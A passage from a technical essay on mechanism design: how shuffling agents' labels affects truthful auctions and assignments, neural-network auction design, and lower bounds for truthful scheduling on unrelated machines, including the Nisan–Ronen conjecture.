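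x̂(i, b∘π) = (1/n!) Σ_τ x(τ(π(i)), b∘τ⁻¹) = x̂(π(i), b).

Averaging a mechanism over all the ways of relabeling the bidders makes it anonymous, because relabeling them again doesn't change the average.

The randomized mechanism is still truthful because each agent, once she has drawn a place, faces the original mechanism from that place. Telling the truth is a best choice there whatever the others report, and a report that is best in every draw is also best on average. But the draw must not depend on the reports. If the seller always doubled the lower bid, Ana would lose by bidding 90 but could win by bidding 69, and she would pay 35.

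For the approximation ratio, let OPT(b) be the benchmark, and suppose the original mechanism achieves at least OPT(b)/α on every list b. In draw σ it achieves at least OPT(b∘σ⁻¹)/α. If the benchmark is symmetric, meaning that it does not change when agents exchange reports, this equals OPT(b)/α in every draw and therefore on average. (The quantity that the designer measures must be symmetric too, as total value is.)

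Relabelling can improve the ratio. In the doubling auction, Ben can win with a value just over half of Ana's, so the ratio is 2 when the benchmark is the highest value. After relabelling, the bidder with the higher value wins at least half the time, so the winner's value averages at least three quarters of the benchmark and the ratio falls to 4/3.

The set of feasible allocations must also be symmetric. Suppose the three bidders want radio licences, and Ana's station would interfere with Ben's but not with Chloe's. A mechanism that gives licences to the first and third bidders on a list works if the list is alphabetical, but shuffling the list could give licences to Ana and Ben. *Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions* (2023) studies only symmetric constraints, and notes that an asymmetric constraint has a symmetric version, the "permutation environment". Using that version makes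 the mathematics work but changes the problem, since Ana's and Ben's real transmitters would still interfere.

### How much a shuffle can gain

Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026), in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*, prove the relabelling result for assigning n items to n agents without payments. They call the trick common and trace its use in auctions to *Competitive Generalized Auctions* (Fiat, Goldberg and colleagues, 2002). In the assignment problem, it greatly improves one well-known mechanism.

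In a *serial dictatorship*, agents take turns to pick their favourite remaining item. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe live 1, 2 and 4 km along a road, and there are garden plots at 2 km, at 4 km and just before the start of the road. Each of them wants the nearest plot. The best assignment gives Ana the plot near the start and gives Ben and Chloe the plots where they live, for a total distance of about 1 km. If they choose in alphabetical order, Ana takes the plot at 2 km, which is slightly closer to her than the one near the start. Ben then takes the plot at 4 km, and Chloe is left with the one near the start. The total is about 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 km. Over the six possible orders, the totals are about 7, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 km, so a random order gives an average of about 2.7 km.

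With n agents, the fixed order can be worse than the best assignment by a factor of 2ⁿ − 1. For a random order, the factor grows at most in proportion to n. Charikar and colleagues prove that this bound is nearly exact, because in some cases the factor reaches the order of n/√(log n). They also prove that the factor is at least 2ⁿ − 1 for every deterministic truthful mechanism that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no reassignment could help one agent without hurting another.

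Shuffling can also erase the differences between mechanisms. Charikar and colleagues cite a theorem by Bade about deterministic, truthful and Pareto-optimal assignment rules in which no agent can change the others' items without changing her own. Randomly shuffling the agents' roles turns any such rule, however elaborate, into a serial dictatorship in random order, where agents take turns choosing from the remaining items.

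### When shuffling does not help

Random relabelling does not help a designer who needs a deterministic rule. In *Derandomization of Auctions*, Aggarwal, Fiat and colleagues (2011) give two reasons for wanting one: bidders do not have to trust the seller's draw, and a revenue guarantee holds every time rather than on average. The designer can replace the lottery with its average if the good is divisible, but not if it is a single item such as a painting. Ashlagi and colleagues observe that if machines can share a job, averaging over all permutations gives an anonymous mechanism that is still truthful and keeps its approximation ratio. That argument does not extend to jobs that a single machine must do. In sales of digital goods, where the seller can make unlimited copies, a deterministic auction can guarantee a good share of the possible revenue only if it uses bidders' identities.

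The other obstacle arises when the seller can infer something about bidders' values from their names. Suppose she can print any number of copies of the painting and offers each bidder a price. She believes that Ana's value for a copy is uniform between 0 and 100, and Ben's between 0 and 40. Her best prices are 50 for Ana and 20 for Ben, which earn 25 and 10 on average, or 35 in total. If she shuffles the names, half the time she offers Ana a copy for 20, which earns 16 on average, and Ben a copy for 50, which he never buys. Her average revenue falls to (35 + 16)/2 = 25.5. She would earn more, about 28.6, by ignoring the names and charging both about 29.

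The shuffled prices are still anonymous and truthful, but the claim about their performance fails because the seller judges prices by average revenue, which depends on who has which prior. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) makes this distinction precise for mechanisms that choose one outcome for everybody. A worst-case measure of a mechanism's shortfall is anonymous whenever the underlying goal is, but an average measure is anonymous only if the prior is too. So if a mechanism guarantees a certain ratio for every list of reports, it keeps that guarantee after a shuffle even when the priors differ. The shuffle may remove any performance above the guarantee that came from using identities.

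If truthfulness holds only in Bayes–Nash equilibrium, different priors can also undermine it, because an agent's best report depends on her beliefs about the others. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) uses relabelling in such a setting. Each committee member privately receives one of two signals, a or b, and averaging over all permutations of the members produces a rule that depends only on how many report a. The proof relies on the members being identical before they receive their signals.

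A partial shuffle sometimes avoids the problem. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2011) proves that the shuffle can be drawn from any family of permutations closed under combination and reversal, and that the resulting mechanism is symmetric under that family. If the seller knows that Ana is a collector but cannot tell Ben from Chloe, she can shuffle only Ben and Chloe. Fiat and colleagues similarly divide bidders into markets and assume that bidders within a market are indistinguishable.

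### When the best rule is already anonymous

A designer who wants to maximise total value does not need to shuffle. VCG maximises it for every list of reports, so using names cannot improve the result. Even if the seller knows that Ana is rich, Ana's bid already shows what she will pay. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the Vickrey auction for identical units is symmetric, deterministic and optimal with or without a prior, apart from tie-breaking.

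Revenue from a single item is a second case, provided that the bidders' values are independent and come from the same *regular* prior. The result goes back to Roger Myerson's work of 1981, and Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, give a short derivation. In a deterministic truthful auction where losers pay nothing, each bidder faces a price o that depends only on the others' bids. Suppose her value lies between 0 and 100, with distribution F and density f. She buys with probability 1 − F(o), so she contributes o(1 − F(o)) to average revenue. The derivative of this expression is

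1 − F(o) − o·f(o) = −φ(o)·f(o), where φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

Here φ is the virtual value, the same quantity that a seller with a favourite uses to compare the other bidders. Since revenue is zero at a price of 100, integrating gives

o(1 − F(o)) = ∫ φ(v) f(v) dv, from v = o to v = 100.

Average revenue therefore equals the average virtual value of the winner. The seller would like to give the painting to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and to keep it if all the virtual values are negative. A prior is regular if φ never falls as v rises. With regular priors, a winner who raises her bid still wins, as truthfulness requires.

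If bidders share one prior, they share one function φ, so the highest bid has the highest virtual value. The optimal auction is a second-price auction with the same reserve price for everybody, set where φ is zero. For values that are uniform between 0 and 100, φ(v) = 2v − 100 and the reserve price is 50. With our three bidders, Ana wins and pays 70. No truthful auction that bidders are willing to join earns more on average, even if it uses names.

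Part of this result follows from randomly relabelling the bidders. When bidders share a prior, relabelling does not reduce average revenue, so some anonymous auction must earn as much as the best name-dependent one. Regularity removes the need for a lottery. If the prior is not regular, the seller has to flatten the virtual value over some ranges of bids. Two bidders with different bids can then tie, and she has to use their identities or a lottery to choose between them.

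### Fair before the draw or after it

The relabelled doubling auction is anonymous only before the coin toss. If the toss favours Ben, he wins the painting with a bid of 70 against Ana's 90, and he would still have won if they had exchanged bids. Truthfulness, however, holds even after the toss. *Competitive Auctions*, by Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues, calls a randomised auction truthful only if it is a lottery over deterministic truthful auctions, so that a bidder has no reason to lie even if she knows the result of the draw. A relabelled deterministic truthful auction always meets this standard.

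Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Random Rank*, draw the same distinction for anonymity. A mechanism is *anonymous in expectation* if swapping people's reports leaves the average outcome unchanged, and *universally anonymous* if it is a lottery over rules that are each anonymous. They study where to place a public facility on a line when people report where they live. A random dictatorship draws a person and builds at her address. Their Random Rank mechanism draws a number k and builds at the kth highest address. If Ana, Ben and Chloe live at 1, 2 and 4 km, both mechanisms choose each address with probability one third. Only Random Rank is universally anonymous, because a rule like "build at the second-highest address" doesn't depend on who reported which address, whereas "build where Ben lives" does.

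Aziz and colleagues defend the stricter standard by pointing out that without it, someone who knows the draw might gain by changing her label. This matters where names are easy to fake. It is weaker as an argument about fairness, because the two mechanisms give everybody the same chances, and it is hard to see how Ana could complain about only one of them.

Ana has a better complaint about the painting. A coin toss is a natural way to break a tie, but the doubling auction uses one to override a difference between her bid and Ben's. The seller can reply that Ana had the same chance of the privilege as Ben, and that the luck would even out over many auctions. This defence is reasonable if the lottery achieves something that no rule without privileges could. Here it doesn't, because a plain second-price auction has a better ratio without giving any bidder a privilege. Where a lottery over privileges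 does raise revenue, the seller has to weigh the gain against complaints like Ana's.

Equal chances do not rule out envy before the draw either. In a serial dictatorship with a random order, an agent may prefer another agent's lottery over items to her own. But Charikar and colleagues cite a recent proof that she never values another agent's lottery at more than √2 times her own.

### Auctions learned by neural networks

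Economists have no general formula for the auction that earns the most when several different items are sold to several bidders. Some researchers therefore train neural networks to find good auctions. One such network, RegretNet (2019), learns an allocation rule and a payment rule that raise revenue while keeping *regret* low. A bidder's regret is the most she could gain by misreporting, given the others' bids, so an auction is truthful exactly when regret is always zero.

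Qin, He and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms*, averaged such networks over all permutations of the bidders, the items or both. This is equivalent to random relabelling, and "permutation-equivariant" is the machine-learning term for a function whose outputs are reordered in the same way as its inputs. They assumed that a bidder's value for a set of items is the sum of her values for each, and that the prior does not change when bidders or items change places. They proved that, under these conditions, averaging leaves expected revenue the same and never raises expected regret. Regret can fall because a bidder must choose one lie before the permutation is drawn, and that lie may help her under some permutations and hurt her under others.

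Qin and colleagues tested RegretNet on auctions with one item and five bidders, whose values were uniform between 0 and 1. It earned 0.658 with an average regret of 0.00016. Averaging the trained network left revenue at 0.658 and cut regret to 0.00007. Building the averaging into training raised revenue to 0.677, with a regret of 0.00013. No truthful auction can earn more on average than Myerson's optimal auction, which earns 0.672, so the excess must come from the remaining regret or from chance in the 5,000 test auctions, for which they give no error bars. Their evidence that symmetry reduces regret is more convincing than their revenue figures.

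Duan, Ma and Deng (2023), in *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?*, applied the same approach to networks that predict the equilibria of games, and found that it can reduce welfare. Their networks treat a player's actions, rather than the players, as interchangeable. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing left and both choosing right are equilibria, but a network that treats left and right as interchangeable can only predict that each player tosses a coin. They then match half the time. In some larger games, the players lose nearly all the possible welfare. The loss vanishes if the players can follow a shared signal, because a single coin toss can then send both left or both right.

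Symmetry is nevertheless now common in auction networks. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that building it in has raised revenue and reduced the number of training examples needed. Guo and colleagues eliminate the regret by keeping the allocation network small enough for a program to check that raising a winning bid never makes it lose. They repair the network if it fails the check, so the resulting auctions are exactly truthful.

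When bidders are not alike, designers let the auction use their identities. *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (2025) describes a network that is symmetric by default but can add a code for each bidder's position when the setting is asymmetric. The network in *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (2023) takes a public description of each bidder along with her bids. It is permutation-equivariant, meaning that if Ana and Ben exchange both bids and descriptions, they exchange outcomes. But if they exchange only their bids, they need not exchange outcomes, because the network may give better outcomes to bidders who fit Ana's description. An auction can therefore be permutation-equivariant in this sense and still be name-dependent.

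## Does using names help when tasks are assigned to machines?

A designer who may use a lottery can shuffle the names without making her worst-case result any worse. If her rule must be deterministic, names might still help. The best-studied test of this is a scheduling problem that Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen introduced in 1999. Names do not improve the worst case there, though researchers did not prove this until 2023.

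### The scheduling problem

A designer must divide jobs among n machines. Each machine has a different owner, and only the owner knows how long it needs for each job. The machines are *unrelated*, meaning a machine can be fast at one job and slow at another, so no single number describes its speed. An owner's payoff is the payment received minus the time the machine spends working. The designer wants to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes.

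VCG minimises total working time instead, so it gives each job to the machine that can do it fastest. Suppose there are three jobs, and that machine 1 needs 1 hour for each, machine 2 needs 1.01 and machine 3 needs 1.02. VCG gives all three jobs to machine 1, which finishes after 3 hours. If each machine took one job, they would all finish within 1.02 hours. With n machines and n jobs, the same construction brings the ratio of these two finishing times as close to n as we like.

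VCG's makespan is never more than n times the best possible makespan, OPT, where n is the number of machines. In the best schedule, each machine works for at most OPT, so the total working time is at most n · OPT. VCG's total is no larger, because it gives each job to the machine that does it fastest. So even if one machine gets every job, it finishes by n · OPT.

The difficulty of computing a schedule does not cause the loss. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2022) point out in *On the Nisan-Ronen Conjecture* that an algorithm that need not be truthful can reach a ratio of 1 with enough computing time, and a ratio of 2 if it has to run quickly.

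### What truthfulness rules out

A truthful mechanism cannot simply compute the best schedule, because its allocations must satisfy a condition called *weak monotonicity*. Fix the reports of all machines but one. That machine's payment p can depend only on the set of jobs it gets, since otherwise it would choose whichever report paid more for the same jobs. Suppose it gets the set S when its times are t, and the set S′ when they are t′. Write t(S) for the total time it needs for S when its times are t. Truthfulness requires

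p(S) − t(S) ≥ p(S′) − t(S′)  and  p(S′) − t′(S′) ≥ p(S) − t′(S).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

t(S) − t(S′) ≤ t′(S) − t′(S′).

So a machine can move from S to S′ only if S has not become faster for it relative to S′. If its times fall for the jobs it has and rise for the jobs it doesn't have, it keeps the same jobs. For example, a machine with no jobs still gets none if all its times rise. In the scheduling problem the converse also holds, so any weakly monotone allocation rule can be made truthful with suitable payments. Finding a good truthful mechanism therefore amounts to finding a good weakly monotone rule.

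Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2. *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2020) gives a modern version of the argument. Two machines can each do a shared job in 1 hour. Each machine also has a private job, which takes it no time but would take the other machine an extremely long time. The mechanism has to give the shared job to one of them, say machine 1. Suppose machine 1's private job now takes 1 hour, and its time for the shared job falls very slightly. Machine 1 must still do its private job, and by weak monotonicity it keeps the shared one as well. It finishes after almost 2 hours, but if machine 2 had done the shared job, both would have finished after 1 hour.

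This argument works whichever machine gets the shared job, so it also covers rules that use names. So VCG is the best deterministic truthful mechanism for two machines, with or without names. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that this holds for every n, meaning that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio better than n.

### The theorem for anonymous mechanisms

Ashlagi and colleagues proved the conjecture for anonymous mechanisms. A list of reports is *ordered* if machine 1 is the fastest at every job, machine 2 is the second fastest, and so on. On any ordered list, a truthful, deterministic and anonymous mechanism with a finite approximation ratio must give every job to machine 1. When the machines take 1, 1.01 and 1.02 hours per job, every such mechanism chooses the same schedule as VCG, which takes 3 hours.

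Because the theorem describes the allocation itself, it yields bounds for other goals with little extra work. One such goal is to minimise the ℓp norm of the machines' loads, which is the pth root of the sum of each load raised to the power p. A larger p puts more weight on the busiest machine, and the makespan is the limiting case. The norm is n if machine 1 does all n one-hour jobs, but about n^(1/p) if the n machines share them equally. No anonymous truthful mechanism can therefore have a ratio better than n^(1−1/p), which is about 1.73 for three machines and p = 2.

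Another goal is to minimise the sum of the times at which the jobs finish. In the three-job example, machine 1 finishes its jobs after 1, 2 and 3 hours, for a sum of 6, while giving each machine one job brings the sum to about 3. The ratio is therefore about 2 with three jobs, but it approaches 3 as the number of jobs grows, and with n machines it approaches n. For all of these goals, VCG achieves the best possible ratio among anonymous truthful mechanisms.

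The proof uses the finite ratio only to establish a property called *decisiveness*. A rule is decisive if, for some constant c, a machine gets every job whenever all its reported times are less than 1/c of every time that any other machine reports. A finite ratio implies this property. Suppose there are k jobs and the ratio is α, and let c = αk. If another machine got a job and needed T hours for it, the makespan would be at least T. But the fast machine could have done all k jobs in less than k · T/(αk) = T/α hours, so the ratio would exceed α.

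The theorem is false without decisiveness. Ashlagi and colleagues mention rules that consider only some of the possible schedules and choose whichever of these has the least total time. Suppose such a rule for three jobs and three machines considers only schedules with one job per machine. It can be truthful and anonymous, and it takes 1.02 hours in the example, which is optimal. But if machine 1 could do each job in 0.001 hours while the others needed a full hour, the rule would take 1 hour, whereas giving machine 1 all three jobs would take 0.003 hours, and the ratio between these times grows without limit as machine 1 gets faster.

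### The proof on a small example

Ashlagi and colleagues illustrate their proof with three jobs and three machines, which need 1, 2 and 3 hours per job, respectively. They want to show that machine 1 gets all the jobs.

The proof first shows that machine 1 gets either all of the jobs or none. Suppose it got jobs 1 and 2 but not job 3. If we lower its times for jobs 1 and 2 to 0.0001 and raise its time for job 3 to 1.01, then by weak monotonicity it still doesn't get job 3. But jobs 1 and 2 now take machine 1 almost no time, so only job 3 matters. The proof is by induction on the number of jobs that matter, and an earlier stage of the induction showed that machine 1 gets every job in such a case, which contradicts its not getting job 3.

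Now suppose machine 1 gets nothing, and we change the machines' times one machine at a time. In each list below, each machine takes the same time on every job.

| List | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | Machine 1 gets nothing, machine 3 gets something |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Machine 1 gets nothing, machine 3 gets something |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | Machine 3 gets everything |
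| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | Machine 1 gets nothing |

1. In list A, machines 2 and 3 share the jobs. Suppose that machine 3 gets at least one.
2. In list B, machine 1 is slower than before, so it still gets nothing. Suppose that machine 3 again gets at least one job.
3. In list C, machine 3 has become faster at every job, so by weak monotonicity it cannot lose all its jobs. It is now the fastest machine, and the fastest machine gets all or nothing, so it gets everything.
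4. In list D, machine 1 has become slower again, so it still gets nothing.
5. **Anonymity:** list D is list A with the reports of machines 1 and 3 exchanged. Machine 3 got at least one job in list A, so machine 1 must get at least one in list D. This contradicts step 4.

Steps 2 and 4 rely only on truthfulness. Step 3 also relies on the claim that the fastest machine gets all or nothing. That claim comes from earlier stages of the induction, which use anonymity in the same kind of exchange, so it may not hold for mechanisms that use names. Assuming that machine 3 gets a job in both A and B is harmless because the full proof considers more possible times for machine 1 than there are other machines. One of those other machines must therefore get a job for at least two of those times, and it serves as machine 3.

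A name-dependent rule can avoid the contradiction. Suppose the designer divides machine 3's times by four and gives each job to the machine with the lowest adjusted time. Machine 3 then gets every job in both list A and list D, and with suitable payments the rule is truthful. But its ratio is much worse than VCG's. If two jobs each take 1 hour on machines 1 and 2 but 3.9 hours on machine 3, machine 3 gets both and finishes after 7.8 hours, when both could be done in 1. The theorem left open whether a cleverer use of names could beat VCG.

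### Would a better mechanism have to be strange?

Ashlagi and colleagues doubted that using names helps, and gave three reasons for studying anonymous mechanisms. The classic scheduling algorithms are anonymous, and there seems to be no algorithmic reason why naming the machines in a particular way should help. The best truthful mechanisms for special cases of the problem were also anonymous. And anonymity is often desirable in itself, because it means the designer does not discriminate. In the short note *VCG is the Best Anonymous Scheduling Mechanism*, Ashlagi, Dobzinski and Lavi (2009) concluded that if the conjecture was false, any reasonably good mechanism must be very "strange".

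The first two reasons are evidence only that nobody had found a use for names. Ashlagi and colleagues also knew that names help in the sale of digital goods, although each bidder there has a single private number instead of a list. They said a similar gap between anonymous and name-dependent mechanisms in scheduling would be remarkable.

Other partial results supported the same conclusion. Researchers had proved the bound of n for mechanisms whose payments are additive across jobs and for those that satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity, as *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (Leucci, Mamageishvili and Penna, 2017) recounts. The paper then identifies two related problems in which no truthful mechanism of any kind can beat n. In one, agents own the links of a network, and the designer wants a path between two points that minimises the largest cost to any agent.

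Scheduling is hard partly because, when one machine's report changes, weak monotonicity may keep that machine's jobs the same, but the other machines can still exchange jobs among themselves. Leucci and colleagues avoid this difficulty by building a network as a chain of junctions. Every route from one junction to the next uses exactly one link from each agent, and no two routes share a link, so if one agent's links stay in the path, the whole path stays the same.

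### From 2 to n

The lower bound for scheduling without anonymity rose slowly. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali raised it from 2 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, in 2007, and Koutsoupias and Vidali raised it to about 2.618 the same year. In 2020, Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças raised it to 2.755, and Dobzinski and Shaulker proved bounds arbitrarily close to 3.

The proof of the 2.618 bound relies on a dilemma. Let *a* be a number greater than 1. Machine 1 needs 1/*a* hours for the first job, 1/*a*² for the second, and so on. For each job, one other machine can do the work, and it takes *a* times as long as machine 1.

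- If machine 1 gets all the jobs, it works for up to 1/a + 1/a² + … = 1/(a − 1) hours, while the other machines could have finished everything in 1 hour. Adding a private job, as in Nisan and Ronen's argument, raises the ratio to 1 + 1/(a − 1).
- If machine 1 misses a job, lower its times for the jobs it does get to zero. By weak monotonicity it still misses that job, which now takes a times as long as it should. A private job for the machine that does it raises the ratio to 1 + a.

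The mechanism can choose the less damaging branch, so the lower bound is strongest when both branches are equally damaging. That requires a = 1/(a − 1), which makes a the golden ratio, about 1.618.

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács then found a version of the dilemma that grows with n. Machine 1 can do each of n − 1 jobs in 1/√(n − 1) hours, and each job has a different alternative machine that needs 1 hour. If machine 1 gets all the jobs, it works for √(n − 1) hours, when they could all be finished in 1. If all but one of the jobs take almost no time and machine 1 doesn't get the remaining one, that job takes √(n − 1) times as long as it should. The hard part was ruling out mechanisms that give machine 1 each job separately but not all of them together. Christodoulou and colleagues did this, and so proved a lower bound of 1 + √(n − 1), the first that increases without limit as machines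 are added.

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács then settled the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023), which proves that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio better than n. The *Journal of the ACM* published the proof in 2026.

### How the full proof deals with names

The proof represents machines as points and jobs as lines between them. Only the two machines at the ends of a line can do that job in a reasonable time. In a *star*, a central machine, the *root*, shares a separate job with each of the other n − 1 machines, the *leaves*.

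Suppose machines i and j share a job and j needs z hours for it. Keep all other times fixed, and let ψ_ij(z) be the threshold for i: it gets the job if it needs less than ψ_ij(z) hours and loses it if it needs more. Under VCG the threshold is z itself. Christodoulou and colleagues look for a star whose leaves all need about z hours and which has two properties:

- **Nice:** the root's n − 1 thresholds add up to at least about (n − 1)z.
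- **Box:** the root gets all n − 1 jobs when its time for each one is just below its threshold.

In such a star, the root works for about (n − 1)z hours, although the leaves could finish everything in about z hours. Adding a job of length z that only the root can do brings its load to nz. The best makespan stays at about z, so the ratio is n.

A name-dependent rule might try to avoid this by giving the root low thresholds. But the thresholds of two machines that share a job are essentially inverse functions, so a low threshold for one means a high threshold for the other. Christodoulou and colleagues use a classical result, Young's inequality, to show that for every a,

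∫ ψ_ij(x) dx + ∫ ψ_ji(x) dx ≥ a², with both integrals running from 0 to a.

If every threshold equals the other machine's time, as under VCG, the two sides are equal. If the designer doubles machine 2's times when she compares it with machine 1, the thresholds are ψ₁₂(z) = 2z and ψ₂₁(z) = z/2. These average 1.25z, which is more than z. Averaging over all pairs of machines then shows that at least one machine can serve as the root of a nice star. The proof for the anonymous case finished by exchanging two machines' reports. This one instead averages over all possible roots, which works because a rule that gives one machine less work has to give another more.

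The box property is harder to establish because a rule can link jobs, so that the root keeps either of two jobs at its threshold but not both. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore place very many parallel jobs between each pair of machines. They then take pairs of parallel jobs, hold everything else fixed, and apply a known description of all truthful rules for two machines and two jobs. Working up from stars with two leaves, they show that almost every star is a box when there are enough parallel jobs.

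### When names can still help

For makespan, then, using names does not improve the worst case. The best ratio for deterministic truthful mechanisms is n with or without names, and VCG, which is anonymous, achieves it. The reason is that truthfulness alone already forces a worst-case loss as large as VCG's, not that anonymity is a mild requirement.

A name-dependent mechanism might still beat VCG when there are few jobs, even though it cannot for arbitrarily many. With three machines and three jobs, the theorem of Ashlagi and colleagues gives a lower bound of 3 for anonymous mechanisms. The best lower bound that Dobzinski and Shaulker proved for all truthful mechanisms of that size was 2.2055, and they did not know whether any had a ratio below 3. The proof of the full conjecture does not settle such small cases because it needs a huge number of parallel jobs.

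Names can also help a designer who knows something about the machines. Suppose she correctly expects the three machines to need 1, 1.01 and 1.02 hours per job. She can assign job 1 to machine 1, job 2 to machine 2 and job 3 to machine 3 without looking at their reports. This assignment rule is truthful and takes only 1.02 hours, but it could take far longer if she were wrong.

*Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) reviews mechanisms that combine predictions with a guarantee against errors. Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan designed a deterministic truthful mechanism that takes a prediction of every machine's times. Its makespan is within a constant factor of the best possible when the prediction is accurate, and within a factor of order n however wrong the prediction is. Such a mechanism has to use names, because an anonymous one with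 a finite ratio must give all the jobs to machine 1 on every ordered list, even a list the designer predicted perfectly.

VCG can look better under an average-case measure. Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou showed that when the machines' times are random and satisfy certain independence and symmetry conditions, VCG's ratio is at most of order log n/log log n, far below n. The case for using names in scheduling is therefore strongest when the designer has reliable information that distinguishes one machine from another.

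The problem is hard because each machine has a whole list of private times. On *related* machines, where job sizes are public and only each machine's speed is private, Archer and Tardos found a truthful mechanism that always achieves the optimal makespan. Lavi and Swamy found an anonymous, deterministic, truthful mechanism with a ratio of 2 for machines whose time for each job is either "low" or "high".

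### How much a lottery helps

When lotteries are allowed, names cannot improve the worst-case ratio, because the machines can be relabelled at random. But a lottery can be better than any deterministic mechanism, and until 2026 nobody knew by how much.

The answer could have depended on which kind of truthfulness is required. A *universally truthful* mechanism is a lottery over deterministic truthful mechanisms. A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if each machine gets its best average payoff by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. This second condition is weaker, so more mechanisms satisfy it. For 100 machines, the best known ratios were about 84 for universally truthful mechanisms and 52.5 for mechanisms truthful in expectation, while the lower bound for both was 1.99.

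In September 2026, Anastasiadis and colleagues proved that the ratio of a universally truthful mechanism is at least about 0.086(n − 1) if its lottery is over a discrete set of mechanisms. Two months later, three papers raised the lower bound to (n + 1)/2 and extended it to every mechanism that is truthful in expectation: *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026), *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) and *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026).

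The number (n + 1)/2 comes from another star. The root shares one job with each of the n − 1 leaves and has one job that only it can do. Every job takes 1 hour on a machine that can do it. If each leaf does its shared job, everything is finished after 1 hour. Because relabelling is free, we can assume that the mechanism treats machines symmetrically. Faced with one shared job alone, it would give the job to each of the two machines with probability one half. If it used the same probabilities for the whole star, the root would work for an average of

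1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours.

But the reports for the whole star reveal which machine is the root, and a mechanism might use this to send the shared jobs to the leaves. The three papers show in different ways that a truthful mechanism cannot gain by doing this. Li converts any truthful mechanism with a finite ratio into a limiting one with the same guarantee, in which a machine's chance of getting a job depends only on the reported times for that job. Wang and colleagues measure how much the allocation of one job depends on groups of other jobs. They limit the size of the groups that can matter and show that a mechanism limited in this way cannot adapt quickly enough as jobs are added to a star.

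The bound is exact for larger numbers of machines. Li gives a mechanism that is truthful in expectation and achieves (n + 1)/2 whenever there are at least seven machines. For fewer machines, some gaps remain:

| Machines | Best deterministic ratio | Best ratio when truthful in expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | About 1.506 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | Between 2.5 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | Between 3 and 3.28 |
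| 6 | 6 | Between 3.5 and 3.63 |
| n ≥ 7 | n | (n + 1)/2 |

Requiring universal truthfulness makes the ratio only slightly worse when n is large. Anastasiadis and colleagues give a universally truthful mechanism whose ratio exceeds (n + 1)/2 by at most the order of √(n log n). In both cases, a lottery roughly halves the worst-case loss for large n.

These mechanisms build on a rule for jobs that machines can share, which gives each machine a share of a job proportional to 1 divided by the square of its time. With times of 1, 1.01 and 1.02, the shares are about 34%, 33.3% and 32.7%. If the machines can split the jobs in these proportions, they finish after about 1.02 hours, as in the best schedule. For jobs that cannot be split, the shares become probabilities. Drawing a machine separately for each job often gives two or three jobs to the same machine, and the average makespan is about 1.9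 hours. Linking the draws so that each machine nearly always gets one job lowers the average to about 1.04 hours. Li's mechanism links the draws in a similar way without changing any job's probabilities. Since a machine's average working time depends only on those probabilities, the linking does not affect its incentives.

### Schedules without envy

A designer who cares about fairness could require envy-freeness instead of anonymity, meaning that no machine would prefer another's jobs and payment to its own. If she knows the times, or can rely on honest reports, this requirement delays completion much less than truthfulness does. In the example with times of 1, 1.01 and 1.02 hours, she can give each machine one job and pay all three the same amount. No machine envies another, and the machines finish after 1.02 hours.

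Envy-freeness sometimes requires a longer makespan. Suppose machine 1 needs 10 hours for job X and 1 for job Y, while machine 2 needs 12 for X and 10 for Y. The fastest schedule gives X to machine 1 and Y to machine 2, and takes 10 hours. Machine 1 will envy machine 2 unless X pays at least 9 more than Y, because Y would save it 9 hours. Machine 2 will envy machine 1 unless X pays at most 2 more than Y. No payments satisfy both conditions. The designer can avoid envy by giving both jobs to machine 1 and paying it between 11 and 22 more than machine 2, but this raises the makespan to 11 hours.

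When we add up the conditions for any exchange of jobs among the machines, the payments cancel, as they did for weak monotonicity. So in an envy-free schedule, no exchange of whole sets of jobs would reduce the total working time. This is less restrictive than VCG, which requires each job to go to the fastest machine.

*Envy-Free Makespan Approximation* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) shows how to find an envy-free schedule whose makespan is within a factor of order log n of the optimum, where n is the number of machines. The previous guarantee was (n + 1)/2. The paper also proves that if machines can share jobs, some envy-free schedule always achieves the optimal makespan. For indivisible jobs, *Tight Lower Bounds on Envy-Free Makespan Approximation* (Fiat and Levavi, 2012) proves that no method can guarantee a factor of smaller order than log n. With 1,000 machines, log₂ n is about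 10, while the best ratio that a deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee is 1,000.

Researchers do not know whether tolerating a little envy would reduce the factor to a constant. *Proportionally Fair Makespan Approximation* (2024) raises this question for a relaxed condition in which a machine discounts its own working time, for instance by half, before comparing its position with another's. The technique behind the earlier lower bound for envy-free schedules does not extend to this condition, so a constant factor remains possible.

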